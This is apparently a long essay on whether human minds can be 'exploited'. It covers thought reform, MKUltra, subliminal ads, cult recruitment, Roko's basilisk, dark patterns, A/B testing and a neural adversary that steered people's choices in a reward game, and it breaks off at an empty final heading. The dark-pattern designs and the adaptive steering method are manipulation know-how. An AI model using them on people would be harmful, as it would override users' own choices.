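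*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) studied 15 Americans through interviews held three to five years after the events. Some had come home repeating Communist slogans but dropped them within a year. A very small number had changed more deeply. They rejected ambition and money, cared more about the poor, and worried that buying a house was self-indulgent, but even they had not transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists.

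This is the best evidence in these studies that deliberate pressure can change what someone values, but it is hard to classify. Most of these people already valued unselfishness, so prison seems to have made that value outweigh others. Some of them knew exactly what their captors had done and were grateful for it, so their cases might not count as cognitive exploits, unless the treatment had also altered the judgement that led them to approve of it.

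The samples are too small and selective to give a precise rate of lasting conversion. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners received the full treatment. Even if Lifton's 25 subjects had been a random sample, one lasting convert among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. His sample was not random, and Schein and colleagues deliberately chose people who had either changed or successfully resisted. No one had measured the prisoners' beliefs before their arrest. Some former prisoners also faced strong pressure at home to renounce what they had said, which could make a conversion look shorter-lived than it otherwise would have.

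The main target of thought reform was the Chinese population, about whom these studies provide much less evidence. Lifton interviewed 15 Chinese intellectuals, but they had left for Hong Kong, often because they disliked thought reform, and satisfied converts had little reason to leave. Schein judged the results in China uneven. Many idealistic young people took up the cause, but when Mao briefly invited people to speak freely, the burst of criticism that followed suggested that many others had only been conforming.

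### Drugs, shocks and hidden messages

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) feared that it was falling behind, and in 1953 it began MKUltra, a secret programme that paid for experiments with LSD, hypnosis, electric shocks and isolation, some of them on people who had not agreed to take part. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron kept patients asleep with drugs for weeks, gave them repeated electric shocks and played them recorded messages for hours. He destroyed large parts of some patients' memories, but the recordings did not instil the new patterns of behaviour he intended.

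The CIA destroyed most of its MKUltra files in 1973, so the record is incomplete. The surviving files describe no reliable way to control a person or implant a belief. The programme is therefore evidence that damaging a person's mind is much easier than controlling it.

Subliminal advertising seemed to take the opposite approach, using messages too brief to notice. It is the closest historical parallel to the imperceptible changes that fool image classifiers. In September 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" during screenings of the film *Picnic* in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Each flash lasted 1/3000 of a second. According to Marsha Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, he claimed that popcorn sales rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%.

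Other researchers could not reproduce the result. According to Business Insider, the cinema's manager had never heard of Vicary, and the building was too small for the audience he claimed. In 1962 Vicary gave an interview about the affair. Ornes (2008), in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, reports that Vicary admitted he had too little data to be meaningful, while Scientific American reports that he admitted faking the study.

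A Canadian broadcaster ran its own test in 1958, flashing "Telephone now" 352 times during a half-hour programme. Telephone use did not rise. Hundreds of viewers wrote in to guess what the message was, and nearly half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard of Vicary. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found a similar effect of expectation in 1991. They gave volunteers self-help tapes with hidden messages for improving memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped half the labels. The hidden messages had no measurable effect, but many listeners believed their memory or self-esteem had improved, depending on which was named on the label.

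Later laboratory studies did find effects, and in 2008 Ornes wrote that the technique might work after all. In 2002, Erin Strahan and colleagues asked people not to drink for three hours, let half of them have some water, and then flashed words related to thirst. The words made people drink more only if they were still thirsty. Johan Karremans and colleagues reported in 2006 that flashing the name of an iced tea brand for 23 milliseconds made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were thirsty.

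These effects are small and usually brief. Charles Trappey's 1996 review put the average correlation between subliminal advertising and consumer choice at about 0.06, which would explain less than half of one percent of the variation in choices. The same year, Greenwald and colleagues found that a hidden word's influence on how people classified the next word vanished after about a tenth of a second. But in a 2016 study by Simon Ruch and colleagues, hidden pairings of faces and occupations still influenced participants' guesses about the pictured people's incomes almost half an hour later. In the drink experiments, the message influenced which drink thirsty people chose but did not make them thirsty.

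### Recruitment to the Unification Church

By the 1970s the debate had moved from prisons to new religious movements. The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954, attracted young adults in Britain and the United States. Many full-time members gave up their careers, lived together and married partners Moon had chosen. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had worked with Schein testing returned prisoners of war, argued that such groups gained similar control over members without imprisoning them. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who often held members against their will and argued with them until they gave up the faith. Lifton later heard that deprogrammers were using a chapter of his book on thought reform, and that cult leaders were studying it too.

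The most detailed evidence on recruitment comes from the British sociologist Eileen Barker. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011), she recalls that a church member asked whether she would study the movement. About two years later she was able to start on her own terms, with outside funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a catalogue of survey data, lists her questionnaire samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

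About 1,000 people attended one of the church's introductory workshops in the London area in 1979, and some 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, though the figure is 10% in a 1984 review of Barker's book in The Spectator. Two years later, about 4% were still members, so at least half of those who joined had left.

*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a study of the church's 21-day programme, found a similar pattern. After the first two days, 71% of participants dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. People who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than people who left late in the programme, but the two groups accepted the church's teachings equally and felt equally close to its members.

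Critics of the brainwashing thesis argue from these figures that people could say no and usually did. Defenders reply that 4% is remarkably high. By one estimate, only about 1% of those at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies answered his call to come forward, and they went home afterward to their families and jobs. Defenders also point to pressure and deception. One participant who insisted on leaving a seven-day workshop in New York State found that no one had called the promised taxi and that their backpack was missing. In California, some recruiters hid the church's identity until guests had made friends in the group.

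A low success rate cannot settle this dispute, because a technique can have a strong effect on only a few people. Flickering light, for example, causes seizures in very few people. A workshop might likewise have a powerful effect on a few susceptible guests, or those guests might have been looking for a group like this and would have joined another one otherwise. Telling these apart would require admitting some applicants at random, turning the rest away and comparing the two groups years later. Neither study did that. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report on cult persuasion by a committee that Singer led, citing a lack of scientific rigour, but said it did not have enough information to take a position on the question.

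### How much the persuader's skill mattered

Thought reform was already a search for whatever would work on a particular person. Schein and colleagues describe judges who made one accusation after another until they found some that the prisoner could not easily refute. Cellmates watched his reactions all day and reported on his progress. In the terms used for attacks on classifiers, the captors had black-box access with plenty of feedback, sometimes for years. They also controlled the prisoner's food, sleep and company. Despite these advantages, they made few lasting converts, which is evidence against the idea that most people have an easily found weakness that others can use to replace their values.

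But the captors were often bad at this search. Biderman found that the interrogators' success tripled as they gained experience, and that some airmen failed to confess only because they could not work out what to confess to. Nearly all the successful cases among Western civilians came from one prison in Peking, whose staff were more skilled and motivated. In a small town, soldiers charged a medical missionary with espionage because they mistook his staplers for telegraph keys, and nothing that happened to him in prison afterwards could make him take their message seriously. Prisoners who spoke little Chinese were also harder to influence. A persuader who knew the prisoner's history, spoke his language perfectly and avoided such blunders would probably have converted more people, so the historical conversion rates are not an upper limit.

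Better information would not give a persuader everything the captors had, though. A persuader who reaches people only through words, as a language model does, leaves them free to sleep, see their friends and check what they hear. Schein thought that new attitudes would last only if they fitted the person's other values and people at home supported them. The recruitment figures also suggest that outside ties keep people from joining even when they accept the message. A well-informed persuader would therefore have to overcome those ties, gradually take their place, or look for people who have few of them. The last option requires no new power over the average mind, because an audience as large as that of the *Pokémon* broadcast will include some people with a rare weakness.

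## Roko's basilisk and the idea of a harmful argument (1988 to 2018)

In July 2010, a member of an internet forum posted an argument that, if correct, endangered anyone who understood it. It concerned a future artificial intelligence (AI) that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to create it. People now call the argument Roko's basilisk, after the author's username and a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. The argument takes a few minutes to read, so it is a better test of whether a small input can do serious harm than thought reform, in which captors controlled a prisoner's surroundings for years.

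### A story about a lethal image

Science fiction writers had imagined deadly messages long before. In Christopher Cherniak's 1978 story "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution", a riddle puts people who come across it into a coma. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains the riddle as an input that the mind, pictured as a computer program, cannot safely process.

The British writer David Langford applied the idea to pictures in "BLIT", a story published in the magazine *Interzone* in 1988. In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford says that people in the story paint deadly fractal images on shop windows and Underground carriages at night, wearing distorting goggles to protect themselves. He told Lightspeed magazine that the story came from wondering about images that human "optical software" can't process. No known picture has this effect, and the nearest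 real case is the flicker in the *Pokémon* broadcast.

The story is indirectly linked to the name "Roko's basilisk". The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of the forum, reports that a commenter on the 2010 post noticed the resemblance to Langford's image. For some months forum members spoke of "the Forbidden Post", and in early 2011 another user coined the present name.

### The post and the ban

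The forum was LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also worked at the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI. He had proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which applies idealized reflection to everyone at once. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.

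Roko criticized that proposal in a post of 23 July 2010. He suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to preventing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, so the AI would arrive sooner. Roko thought this unjust and concluded that no one should build an AI of this kind. Popular accounts often wrongly describe the post as an appeal for donations.

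He also suggested that potential victims could escape by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate any winnings. Under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the buyer would win and donate the money. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, Roko answered "sure".

Yudkowsky replied furiously, partly in capital letters. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligent blackmailers, because only such thinking could give the blackmailers a reason to carry out their threats, though he doubted anyone knew enough to think about them in that way. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments, and he banned the topic. Moderators enforced the ban for years, sometimes without telling the people whose comments they removed. In *Best career models for doing research?*,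 a thread from December 2010, one commenter learned of the removal only after wondering why nobody had replied to them.

The ban ended in October 2015. By then Yudkowsky had explained himself in Reddit posts, which LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, reproduces. He wrote that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that some variant might work and saw no benefit in exposing readers to any of them. His original comment, which was about blackmail by future AIs in general, is consistent with this, but it also shows that he took the general mechanism seriously at the time. He later called the deletion a huge mistake.

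### The reasoning, step by step

A blackmailer usually has to deliver a threat, but Roko's AI does not exist yet, so it cannot send one. Roko's argument therefore needs a theory of choice in which a later decision can matter to an earlier one without causing it.

Such theories grew partly out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In LessWrong's version, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing). Under *causal decision theory*, in which only an action's effects count, each player should defect.

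But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both choose alike. The only possible results are then $10 each and $1 each, so cooperating looks better. Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* recommends cooperating because it treats the two choices as results of the same reasoning. The players do not need to communicate, or even to live at the same time.

LessWrong uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to explain how blackmail might arise. Alice must decide whether to leave money for Bob, a program that will start running long after her decision. He will do things she likes if she left him money, and things she hates if she did not. Alice can read Bob's code, so she knows this and has a reason to pay. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would not punish her once her decision was past, and she could see that in his code too. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might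 punish her, because her prediction and his behaviour depend on the same program.

Roko put the future AI in Bob's place and present-day people in Alice's. For the threat to work, all of the following must be true:

1. Someone will build an extremely powerful AI that aims to benefit humanity, and any delay costs lives. (About 150,000 people die every day.)
2. The AI will reason in a way that lets it carry out a threat when doing so can no longer cause anything useful.
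3. People today can predict the AI well enough for their choices to depend on what it will really do.
4. Some of them will respond by giving more, instead of ignoring the threat or trying to stop the AI.
5. The AI will judge that the lives it saves outweigh the suffering it inflicts.
6. It can find out who knew and punish them. If they have died, it can punish simulations of them, and they care about those simulations as they care about themselves.

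These conditions also explain why knowing about the argument is supposed to be dangerous. A person who has never heard of the AI cannot respond to its threat, so punishing that person would serve no purpose. On this reasoning, a reader becomes a possible target by understanding the argument.

### Why the threat fails

The simplest objection is that the AI would gain nothing from punishing people. By the time it exists, they have either donated or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that.

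The best reply is that an AI might benefit from choosing a policy and keeping to it even when doing so no longer helps. Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, discusses an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 had it landed the other way. It has landed the other way, and he asks for the $5. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth ($1,000,000 − $5) ÷ 2, or nearly $500,000, on average. A programmer would want an AI that pays, and such an AI might also carry out an old threat.

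This reply defeats the objection in its simple form, but it depends on God's ability to predict what you would do. In the basilisk, people have to predict the AI, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on that. Suppose that a donation is worth 100 units to the AI and punishing someone costs it 10. Let *p* be the chance that a person donates if the AI really will punish, and *q* the chance if it won't. Compared with never punishing, the policy of punishing non-donors gains the AI

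(*p* − *q*) × 100 − (1 − *p*) × 10.

If people could read the AI's code, *p* might be 30% and *q* 10%, and the policy would gain 20 − 7 = 13 units. But someone who has only read a forum post cannot tell an AI that will punish from one that won't. A frightened reader might have a 30% chance of donating in either case, so the policy would gain 0 − 7 = −7 units. The AI would receive the donations that fear produces whether or not it punished anyone. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a blackmailing AI would prefer people to believe the threat and then not spend anything on carrying it out. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough about such an AI to rule this out. This objection is decisive for people today, but it would be weaker for two AIs that could inspect each other's programs.

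Another objection is that people can make the threat useless by ignoring it. If nothing the AI does will make a person donate, *p* equals *q*, and punishment is a waste. Yudkowsky recommends accepting mutually beneficial deals and refusing blackmail. In his example of how to refuse, two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. He accepts that demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more.

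A defender of the basilisk can answer that not everyone would refuse, and that an AI threatening millions of people needs only some to give in. LessWrong also acknowledges that no one has formally worked out how to design an agent that blackmail cannot exploit. These are fair points about threats in general, but they do little to support Roko's argument. The argument requires an AI that can predict each person accurately, and such an AI has no reason to punish those who would have refused anyway. Fear alone does not expose anyone to punishment either, since the AI has a motive to punish only people who would give in.

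The remaining objection is one that philosophers have long made to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are so great. There are many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing out of self-interest. Likewise, one AI might punish people who failed to help it, and another might punish people who helped its rival or gave in to threats, so the possible punishments cancel out if they are equally likely.

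They may not be equally likely, since many people want to build an AI that helps humanity and hardly anyone wants one that punishes its supporters. Even a slight difference in likelihood, multiplied by an enormous punishment, could seem a reason to obey. But no one can say which is more likely. Yudkowsky noted that if he expected a design to torture people, he would build a different one, and an AI that cared about people might well discourage giving in to blackmail. The threat remains possible, but no one can know which action would be safer. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko accepted this objection in 2020.

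### Who was frightened, and who was persuaded

Several people close to the events reported distress. Roko wrote in his post that someone at the Singularity Institute had already had nightmares from worrying about the idea. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky mentioned "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" but gave no numbers or details. A few months later, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, meaning both his own argument and the forum's wider thinking about future technology. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article because LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with a fear they could not discuss on the forum.

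Reports of nervous breakdowns are hearsay. The New York Observer printed one as a rumour, and Wikipedia's article on LessWrong later attributed a similar claim to Yudkowsky, though its cited sources did not support this.

In a 2016 survey of the LessWrong community, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The figures suggest that the anxiety affected a minority but was not rare. The respondents were volunteers, however, and the question did not distinguish brief unease from months of dread, so the figures cannot show how many people suffered badly.

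Far fewer people seem to have been convinced. Commenters on the original post mostly rejected the argument. In 2014, David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that at least some LessWrong members believed all its premises, but LessWrong replies that outside writers had no evidence of this beyond the ban itself. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* does mention forum members who tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that a future AI could not reconstruct them. Roko's lottery plan, which cost very little, is the clearest recorded case of someone claiming to act on the argument.

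The ban probably did more than the argument's merits to spread it. LessWrong's members ignored most strange posts and might have forgotten this one within weeks, but outsiders heard that a forum devoted to rationality had forbidden an idea. RationalWiki became the main source on it for several years, since no one could explain it on LessWrong. *Slate* and the webcomic *xkcd* brought it to a wider public in 2014. By 2018 it had reached celebrity news, as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts. Most people who heard of it this way had never accepted the decision theory it needs, so they had little reason to be persuaded.

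### Fear without belief

Some distressed readers were fairly sure the argument was silly but remained frightened. A fear can persist despite such a belief, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

Psychiatrists know this pattern from obsessive-compulsive disorder, especially *scrupulosity*, the fear of having sinned or offended God. The preacher John Bunyan described something like it in his 1666 autobiography. A thought urging him to "sell" Christ kept returning against his will. When he felt he had finally given in, he fell into a long despair, believing he had committed an unforgivable sin. Many people with obsessions feel that having a bad thought is as wrong as acting on it, or makes the feared event more likely. The basilisk turns that feeling into an argument, in which thinking about the punishment brings it on.

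If the comparison with obsessions holds, Yudkowsky's instruction not to think about blackmailers was likely to make matters worse. In a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of it. When later allowed to think of it, they did so more often than people who had never been told to suppress the thought. Therapists usually treat obsessions by having patients face the feared thought without performing rituals or seeking reassurance. The ban encouraged avoidance, and moderators deleted many counterarguments. The comparison is still only an analogy, because the reports of distressed readers do not include diagnoses.

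The basilisk was a weak cognitive exploit. It was supposed to make people donate, and there is hardly any sign that it did. It relied on people's existing values rather than giving them new ones, since it could only threaten people who already feared punishment and might already want to help humanity. Its main effect was on how some people felt. This effect resembled an exploit because they would gladly have got rid of it, but understanding the argument's mistake did not always remove it.

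The argument also needed much more input than the post itself. Readers had to have absorbed ideas about superintelligence, decision theory and simulated minds from many earlier posts. They had to be willing to follow an argument to a bizarre conclusion, which is a general weakness of explicit reasoning. The basilisk troubled some people who had that background and merely amused most others, so in the terms used for image classifiers, it transferred badly.

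### Information hazards

Yudkowsky defended the deletion as the right way to treat a possible *information hazard*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used in a draft the year before Roko's post. The published version, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), defines it as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a simple example.

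Roko's argument is unsound, so it is not what Bostrom calls a *commitment hazard*, in which knowing something true weakens a person's position against an opponent. If it were sound, it would fit the definition, because a blackmailer has no power over a target who is unaware of the threat.

One of Bostrom's examples suggests how Roko's argument might still qualify. Bob believes that a certain scripture is entirely true and is determined to obey it, but he doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. Telling him this would be truthful, but it would harm him because of his other beliefs. Bostrom calls this an *ideological hazard*. Similarly, it is true that Roko's conclusion more or less follows from certain assumptions, and this information can harm someone who already holds them.

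The distress falls under what Bostrom calls a *psychological reaction hazard*, a category that also covers ordinary bad news. His *neuropsychological hazard* may better describe what happened to readers who were frightened by something they did not believe. It covers harm that comes from the particular way human brains work and that a more ideal mind would avoid. His example is photosensitive epilepsy, including the seizures triggered by the *Pokémon* broadcast.

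Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy makes it look valuable. The British government's effort to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, helped make it a bestseller. He suggests that when the danger comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more. That approach would have suited the basilisk, because the fear depended on hearing the threat without the reasons it fails.

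### Statements designed to divide people

In "Sort by Controversial", a short story published on his blog in 2018, Alexander imagined a deliberate search for the most disturbing argument, which Roko had not attempted. Programmers at a small company train a model on Reddit posts to write popular ones, then have it write the most controversial ones. One of its statements is about their own work. Some of the programmers find it obviously true and others obviously false, neither side can believe the other is sincere, and the quarrel wrecks the company. Alexander calls these *scissor statements*, and later in the story they threaten whole countries.

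The title refers to a real way of ranking posts. Code published by Reddit calculates a post's controversy score by raising its total number of votes to a power. That power is the smaller of its two counts (votes for and votes against) divided by the larger. A post with 500 votes each way scores 1,000¹ = 1,000, while one with 900 votes for and 100 against scores 1,000^(1/9), or about 2.2. The score therefore gives an optimizer a clear target, but it doesn't reward posts for being true or useful.

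The story is fiction and provides no evidence that scissor statements exist, although an online bibliography, the *'adversarial examples (human)' directory*, lists it among laboratory studies. Statements that split opinion are easy to find, because people already disagree about abortion and gun control. The statements in Alexander's story are much more powerful, since they turn people who got along into enemies over something they had never argued about. The closest real case may be the photograph of the dress, though it was not found by searching for something divisive and seems to have ended few friendships.

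A proper test would start with groups of people who work well together and a subject on which they have no settled opinions. Researchers would use one set of volunteers to look for divisive statements, then try the most divisive ones on new groups. Other groups, chosen at random, would discuss ordinary statements on the same subject. The researchers would measure how evenly each statement split people, how certain people were of their views, and whether they still wanted to work together, immediately and months later.

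If the chosen statement split people more than the ordinary statements did, that would show that search can find divisive sentences. If people became hostile but regretted it after learning how the researchers had chosen the statement, that would be evidence of a cognitive exploit. Even lasting hostility would not show that anyone's values had changed, because a quarrel can also expose an existing difference in values.

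## Interfaces and reward schedules that steer choices (2010 to 2026)

In 2010 the British designer Harry Brignull began documenting website designs that tricked visitors into buying or signing up for things by mistake. He called them *dark patterns*. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not otherwise make, to the designer's benefit. For example, an online shop might tick the box for a paid extra in advance, or print the real price in small grey type. In *confirmshaming*, the button for refusing an offer is labelled with an embarrassing statement, such as "I don't care about protecting my data". In *obstruction*, a customer has to click through several extra screens to reach the cancellation page.

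Some dark patterns deceive people, while others only wear them down. A customer who gives up at the fourth cancellation screen may fully understand what the company is doing. Both kinds change a person's choice but usually leave their values alone. Researchers can easily count choices on a website, so they know much more about the size of these effects than about those of thought reform or the basilisk.

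### How much dark patterns change choices

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested such designs on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census. Participants first answered questions about privacy for ten minutes. A screen then told them that the researchers had identified them and signed them up for a data protection plan, which would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. The researchers revealed this deception only at the end, so participants decided whether to keep the plan believing that their own money was at stake.

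Each person saw one of three versions, assigned at random. In the plain version, people could accept or decline. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and people who picked the second had to select a statement that they did not wish to protect their data. The aggressive version kept these steps and made anyone who still refused sit through up to three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and then answer a final question in which "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

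| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | Expressed anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% | 5.7% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 6.1% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 12.8% |

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance without making people noticeably angrier, and that only 1.5% of participants quit. He calls these mild designs the most insidious. 11.1% quit when shown the aggressive version, which might deter a company from using it.

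A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested the designs separately. One question was whether participants would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third answered yes, which meant accepting it, but only half of those people said afterwards that they had accepted, so the other half had made a mistake by their own account. These mistakes are close to a classifier's wrong label, because a small change in wording produced the wrong answer and what the person meant to do is a clear standard of correctness.

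The plan's acceptance rate was 19.8% at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the first month was free, and 73.7% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after that. Strahilevitz thinks the share who would really have cancelled is probably much lower.

The designs had a larger effect on people with less education. In the second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no more than a high school diploma, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a bachelor's degree or more. The less educated group still accepted less often overall. In the first experiment, after the researchers controlled for income and other differences, the link with education held for the mild dark patterns but not for the aggressive ones.

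A pre-set option can have a much larger effect than any of these. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a chapter by Brignull from Deceptive Design, describes a Chilean government study of more than 70,000 people. Some saw a cookie banner with tracking already switched on, and others saw one with it switched off. The share who rejected tracking was 86 percentage points higher in the second group. Most people evidently left the setting as they found it, so the result is weak evidence of what they wanted.

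Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, examined whether people can resist dark patterns when they try to. According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the research, they built a realistic copy of a video streaming site and had more than 1,700 people create accounts on it, each making six privacy decisions. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time and the other half to choose as they normally would.

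Several designs, including *nagging* (repeatedly asking people to reconsider a private choice), made people in both groups give up more privacy. The effects appeared at every level of education, so schooling offers less protection than the earlier figures might suggest. The dark patterns made it harder for people to act on a preference they already had. A large majority refused to let the company sell their data when they could see the option to refuse, and a substantial minority managed to refuse even with the dark patterns in place.

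### Product tests as a search

Companies can find such designs without knowing why they work. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows visitors different versions of a page and compares how many of them click, sign up or pay. It keeps the highest-scoring version, then tests it against new alternatives. The company is optimizing in the same sense as the searches that fool image classifiers, although it tries far fewer options.

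These tests can detect small effects, as a harmless example shows. In 2013 the British government tested eight versions of a page that invited drivers to join the organ donor register after they had renewed their vehicle tax. More than a million people took part. On the basic page, 2.3% of visitors registered. On the best one, which asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, 3.2% did. If the versions shared a million visitors equally, each had 125,000, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between two versions by about 0.065 percentage points. The observed difference of 0.9 points is about fourteen times that, and even a 0.2-point improvement would have been detectable.

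Noise in human responses makes people difficult targets for a black-box search, but it is a minor obstacle for a busy website because visitors supply many responses through ordinary use. Small gains can also accumulate. If a company makes twenty changes in a row and each raises sign-ups by 2%, the total rises by 1.02²⁰ − 1, or about 49%. The real gain would probably be lower, since some apparent improvements are flukes and others overlap.

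The British team credited its result to reciprocity, the urge to return a favour. That may be right, but the test measured only registrations, so the page would have won whatever made it effective. The cuckoo chick's begging call may also have been selected for its effect, regardless of why it worked, and chatbots that companies train on users' approval go through a similar selection.

An A/B test also leaves out whatever the company doesn't measure. If the company counts only sales, a page that confuses customers can beat one that informs them. A company that also counts complaints may reject the aggressive designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment but would probably keep the mild ones. Deceptive Design observes that once a business has statistical evidence that a design is more profitable, it is likely to adopt that design with little further discussion.

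In practice, designers often start from a known bias, and marketing firms publish lists of biases as ideas for tests. Designers then keep the ideas that test well. Unlike a search over pixels, these tests can only compare pages that someone has already written.

### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans AI systems that harmfully exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Most dark patterns do not involve AI and fall under other rules, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids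 online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A 2010 law also requires companies that sell subscriptions online to state the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. California's privacy law goes further and does not treat an agreement obtained through dark patterns as consent, even if the company told no lies.

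In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, the largest penalty so far, to settle an FTC case over its Prime subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their informed consent and made it hard for them to leave. Manikandan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that most federal rules ban specific practices and cannot keep up with new designs. She describes a proposal by the law professor Lauren Willis to make companies measure how their designs affect users and meet targets set by regulators. Product testing would then serve users' interests, because a company would have to show that its customers understood what they had agreed to.

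Strahilevitz favours a simpler test, which is whether the options are treated symmetrically. If a site asks people who refuse an offer whether they are sure, it must ask people who accept it too. If joining takes two clicks, leaving should not take ten. Inspectors can check rules like these by counting, much as broadcasters can count flashes per second. But fixed rules also encourage companies to look for designs the rules don't cover. The University of Chicago Law School reports early findings that California's regulations are working, but that companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing dark patterns that regulators did not foresee.

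### A network trained to steer people

A/B tests compare a few designs and usually treat every visitor alike. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated the search for ways to steer choices and made it respond to each person. Their method comes directly from research on adversarial examples. They could not practise on people hundreds of thousands of times, so they built a model to stand in for people and attacked that first.

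The first experiment was a simple game. On each of 100 turns, a player picks the left or right square and sees either a smiley face, which is worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each turn, a program decides whether each square will pay. Players never learn what the other square would have given them. The program is designed to make them pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it cannot make the target pay more often. This rule has the same role as a perturbation budget.

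The attack had three steps.

1. Dezfouli and colleagues took existing records of 484 people playing the game and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that it carried a summary of earlier turns forward in its memory. It was also very small. For this game, Dezfouli and colleagues used a memory of only ten units.
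2. They stopped training that network and set a second one, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary scored a point whenever the simulated player picked the target. Over many games, it learned which turns to reward. It could read the first network's memory, so it had white-box access to the simulated player.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, whom they recruited online. The first network followed each person's choices and updated its memory, and the adversary used that memory to assign the next rewards.

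The new players picked the target 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might lead one to expect 50%. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the simulated players, so about three quarters of its effect transferred to people.

The adversary mainly placed the target's rewards on turns when people were likely to pick it, and the other square's rewards on turns when they weren't. It usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a player had settled on that square, it started using up the other square's rewards. If a player picks the target nine times out of ten and the adversary puts 20 rewards on the other square, the player will find about two of them, whereas someone choosing at random would find about ten. The player then sees even less reason to switch. When a player did try the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. It also detected players who tended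 to alternate, and placed the other square's rewards on turns when they were likely to go back to the target.

These tactics depended on an accurate model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against *Q-learning*, a standard formula in which a player keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary led players who followed the formula to choose its target option 73.4% of the time, but the network that imitated people did so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. An exploit that works well on one kind of learner can lose most of its effect on another, even in the same game.

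### Errors, trust and fair outcomes

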